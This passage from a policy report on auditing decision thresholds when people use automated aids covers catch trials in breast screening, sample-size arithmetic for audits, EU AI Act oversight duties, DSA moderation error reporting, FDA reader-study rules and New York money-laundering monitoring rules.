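Planting true cases raises the prevalence a reviewer sees, which tends to lower her threshold. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried to use this effect to replace the second reader in breast screening. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, modelled on practice in the Australian state of Victoria, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image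 and spent the time saved on extra images, called catch trials, that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials and got feedback only on them.

The catch trials lowered the threshold in both experiments. When the targets were blurred discs resembling tumours, false positives almost tripled, to about 20%, while d′ stayed roughly the same. With letters as targets, there was weak evidence that d′ improved. Chen and Howe concluded that the method wasn't worth a clinical trial.

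The individual thresholds probably fell by more than these joint results suggest, because false positives rose even though the voting rule used with catch trials should have reduced them. In the double-reading arrangement, a flag needed agreement from two of three people. With catch trials, it needed agreement from the first person and at least one of two reviewers. If everyone had a false-positive rate of 10% and made independent errors, the joint rate would be 2.8% under the first rule and 1.9% under the second.

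Earlier experiments inserted short bursts of images, half of which had targets. According to Chen and Howe, the bursts lowered thresholds in the ordinary images that followed, but the effect wore off within a few dozen images. d′ didn't change in one study with luggage images, but it improved in two others, with cytologists and newly trained airport screeners. So planted cases may sometimes help people search better, and an institution could reasonably use them for training. But if an auditor uses them to measure thresholds, they also shift those thresholds.

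An audit would plant far fewer cases than these experiments did, but they could still shift the reader's threshold enough to matter. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 50 of which show cancer, and the auditor adds another 50 cancers. This doubles the odds that an image shows cancer. If she treated the planted cancers as real patients and adjusted fully, her best c would fall by 0.35, more than the shift of 0.2 that the audit is meant to detect. Real adjustment is probably much smaller. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study changed their c between the clinic and the laboratory by about 15% of the amount given by the formula, and the same fraction here would be a shift of 0.05.

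Three precautions would limit the problem. The auditor can plant cases at the same low rate before and after a change, so that any effect of planting on the threshold largely cancels out. The auditor can also hold back feedback until the end of the period, because reviewers who get immediate feedback only on true cases learn about their misses but not their false positives. Finally, the auditor can plant cases only in randomly chosen weeks and compare how many ordinary cases reviewers flag in weeks with and without planted cases.

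### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a change between two equally long periods, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. When the radiologist in the first worked example lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, her false-positive rate rises from 6.7% to 9.7%, and the formula gives about 1,300 women without cancer in each period. Her hit rate rises from 69.1% to 75.8%, which takes about 700 women with cancer. At a prevalence of 1%, that means 70,000 mammograms in each period.

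At 5,000 mammograms a year, she would need a little over three months to detect the rise in false positives, but 14 years on each side of the change to detect the rise in hits. The earlier estimate of nearly 50,000 mammograms was based on missed cancers alone and an even chance of success. An 80% chance would require nearly 100,000 by that method, so it is worth counting the hits too.

Recording the first judgment means the audit needs far fewer cases, because the auditor can compare two answers to the same case. Suppose the aid alone lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 and only ever changes a no into a yes. Six such changes are then enough for a statistically significant result.

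| | To detect the rise in false positives | To detect the rise in hits |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods compared | 1,300 women without cancer in each | 700 women with cancer in each |
| Mammograms needed, both periods together | 2,600 | 140,000 |
| First and final answers compared | 260 women without cancer | 120 women with cancer |
| Mammograms needed | 270 | 12,000 |

Real aids also change some answers from yes to no, which raises these numbers. The comparison would show the effect of advice, but it would miss any shift that had already affected the first answer, such as one caused by a heavier caseload or a new triage rule.

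With either method, the evidence of harm to healthy women arrives long before the evidence of benefit to women with cancer. After three months, the owner of the threshold may know that false positives have risen by 45% but not whether hits have risen too. Waiting for proof would leave the new threshold in place for years. A better rule would be to investigate once the flag rate leaves its band, and to decide in advance who may restore the old setting.

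### What the rules now require

Regulators already require a good deal of testing, but most of it concerns the software alone.

| Rules | What somebody must measure or record | Threshold covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The system's accuracy | Software |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Logs and monitoring, with no error rate for decisions | None directly |
| EU Digital Services Act | Error rates of automated moderation | Software |
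| US rules for aids that detect or diagnose disease | Readers' performance with the aid, before sale | Person and aid, in a study |
| US rules for triage software | Time to review and the algorithm's accuracy | Software |
| New York rules on money laundering | Limits in transaction-monitoring software | Software |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they don't apply yet. After a postponement in July 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes law enforcement and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices. The Act exempts military systems and wouldn't cover British police forces or American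 courts.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. The Act does not specify an acceptable joint error rate for the two people confirming a match.

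The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A hospital can't work out from these figures how many patients its doctors will flag. The article also requires systems to cope with errors that arise from their interaction with people, which is the closest it comes to addressing how well people and systems perform together.

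The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the hospital or police force that uses the system. It must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. A hospital that kept breast screening logs for only six months would delete them before most missed cancers came to light, since MASAI needed two years of follow-up. Automatic logs also might not include the reviewer's first judgment. Police who search stored images for faces must report every year on their use of the system, but Article 26 doesn't require them to include the number of wrong matches.

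*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The evidence on patent examiners and immigration officers supports the point about context, because deadlines and supervisors, which providers don't control, changed their decisions. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, counts adjusting a system's risk settings as part of oversight. He also warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

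The Commission could fill part of the gap without a new law. The amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, provides for guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, and these guidelines could recommend measuring joint error rates. The Act also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, for regulated products covered by safety laws that protect people equally well. Those decisions may affect whether medical software ends up with stronger or weaker checks on its users.

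### Error rates on online platforms

Reporting under the Digital Services Act is further along. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced that the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. Using the templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), providers report the accuracy, PPV (called "precision") and hit rate (called "recall") of automated removals for each type of moderation system. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by language, which could reveal that a system is more lenient in Danish than in German.

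These figures leave out human moderators. Platforms report how many moderation measures were not fully automated, but not how many of those were wrong. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the law doesn't specify what data or standard of truth to use when measuring accuracy, and that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare. The hit rate is especially hard to measure, because a platform can estimate it only by examining a sample of the posts it left up.

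Counts of decisions and appeals are a poor substitute for error rates. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more legitimate posts, as it would after lowering its threshold. The counts don't show what share of removals were wrong, because many people never appeal. In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish error rates for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally.

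Platforms produce these reports themselves, which is why Zornetta (2026) sees the Act's independent audits as one of its most significant innovations. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) treats inconsistencies in Instagram's figures as possible signs of misreporting. A hospital or police force that audited its own threshold would need a similar outside check.

### Medical devices in the United States

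US device rules come closest to the effective threshold. According to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), makers of software that marks suspicious areas must show that it improves readers' performance when used as instructed. The guidance notes that the result may depend on when the marks appear, what they look like and how many there are. The eCFR rule for software that helps diagnose cancer also requires evidence of better reader performance. For triage software, FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* lists tests of how quickly clinicians reach the prioritised images and how accurate the algorithm is. These tests don't measure what the clinicians then decide.

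A decision aid can improve readers' performance while also lowering their threshold for calling an image abnormal. Innolitics summarises a reader study of one device in which the hit rate rose by 13.6 percentage points with the aid and the false-positive rate rose from 16.8% to 23.9%. The area under the ROC curve also improved, so the device helped readers distinguish abnormal images from normal ones. If one image in ten is abnormal, these changes produce about five extra false positives for each extra hit. If one in a hundred is abnormal, they produce about 52, and a clinic could reasonably reject that ratio even if it would accept five.

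Some documents state the software's own cut-off, or operating point. A table in RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives one result at an operating point of 0.3849. Without the error rates at that setting and a reason for choosing it, a hospital can't tell how the maker weighed misses against false positives. For software that predicts future disease, the FDA goes further by requiring the maker to clinically justify the performance goals for its validation study, according to Innolitics' summary, *DEN240047 · Clairity, Inc* (2025). If makers had to express that justification as a ratio of false positives to misses, hospitals could compare it with their own.

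The FDA's tests take place before sale, often on enriched lists of cases, where readers may apply different thresholds from those they use on patients. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to exempt several types of radiology software from this review, citing the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Failures may be silent, as the Radiological Society of North America had warned in a published comment on the proposed exemption, because a missed finding doesn't set off an error message.

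Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans for updates. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves them in advance. The plan resembles the change log an audit needs, but it covers only the manufacturer's own changes. Hospital accreditation could cover the rest. The American College of Radiology suggested in its published comments that accreditation could add safeguards beyond oversight of the device or its manufacturer. An accreditor can ask about radiologists' flag rates, caseloads and consensus meetings, which a device regulator seldom sees.

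### Money-laundering controls

Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks it supervises to document the thresholds in their monitoring software, test them before and after introducing them, and keep checking that they still make sense. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance. The thresholds are therefore written down and someone is accountable for them, which the other rules mostly don't require.

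A bank's alert limits set only the software's threshold. After an alert, an analyst decides whether to report the customer, and her threshold may shift when the bank changes the limits. If the bank lowers a limit and the number of alerts doubles with the same staff, analysts may close the new alerts faster and with less investigation. The bank might then file no more reports than before. To audit the joint threshold of the software and the analyst, the bank would have to follow a sample of transactions through to the analyst's decision and have someone else investigate them independently.

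### Objections to explicit thresholds

Reviewers may game a stated target. A radiologist whose flag rate is too low could get back inside the band by recalling a few more women at random, though in the worked example this would find about one cancer for every 300 women recalled. Targets for individual flag rates would also penalise reviewers whose lower skill justifies a different rate, as in the pneumonia example. The targets at UnitedHealth and ICE rewarded staff for agreeing with the software, whereas an audit should reward correct decisions. It would be safer to apply the band to a whole programme, combine it with checks on missed cases, and use an individual's figures to start a conversation instead of setting her pay.

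Publishing a threshold could also help people to evade it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers illegally split their deposits to stay below that figure. The risk of evasion is a good reason to keep the exact rules in fraud and money-laundering software confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide the accepted ratio of errors. A launderer who learns that his bank tolerates 50 false alerts for each real one still doesn't know which transfers will trigger an alert. The risk doesn't apply to cancer diagnosis, because patients can't alter their tumours to fall below a cut-off. Where secrecy is justified, an independent regulator can still see the setting and the test results.

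A fixed ratio may also ignore differences between cases. An unnecessary biopsy is worse for a frail woman of 85 than for a healthy woman of 55, and a week in jail does more harm to a defendant who will lose his job. An institution can't foresee all such differences, but it can allow for some by setting several ratios and letting reviewers depart from them if they record why. Judges have good grounds to resist letting a number decide a case. But an auditor can use a ratio to check whether a court's decisions as a whole match the values the court professes, while leaving each judge free to weigh the evidence.

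Institutions may also avoid writing down their thresholds because they fear legal liability. A hospital that states how many false recalls it will accept for each cancer found also admits that it will knowingly miss some cancers, and a patient's lawyer could quote that in court. The hospital misses those cancers whether or not it states the ratio, but stating it may increase its legal risk. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting institutions that follow a published and properly reasoned threshold.

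The work required varies widely between fields. If recording a first answer takes five seconds, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year spends about seven extra hours on it, and cancer registries may already supply the later diagnoses. In insurance, somebody has to read the files, and at 20 minutes each, an independent review of 1,000 claims takes more than 330 hours. That is a lot of work, but Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, so a yearly review of that size would cover less than 1% of them. Planted cases create a different kind of work, because staff must intercept each one before it leads to a letter to a fictitious patient or a police search for a fictitious suspect.
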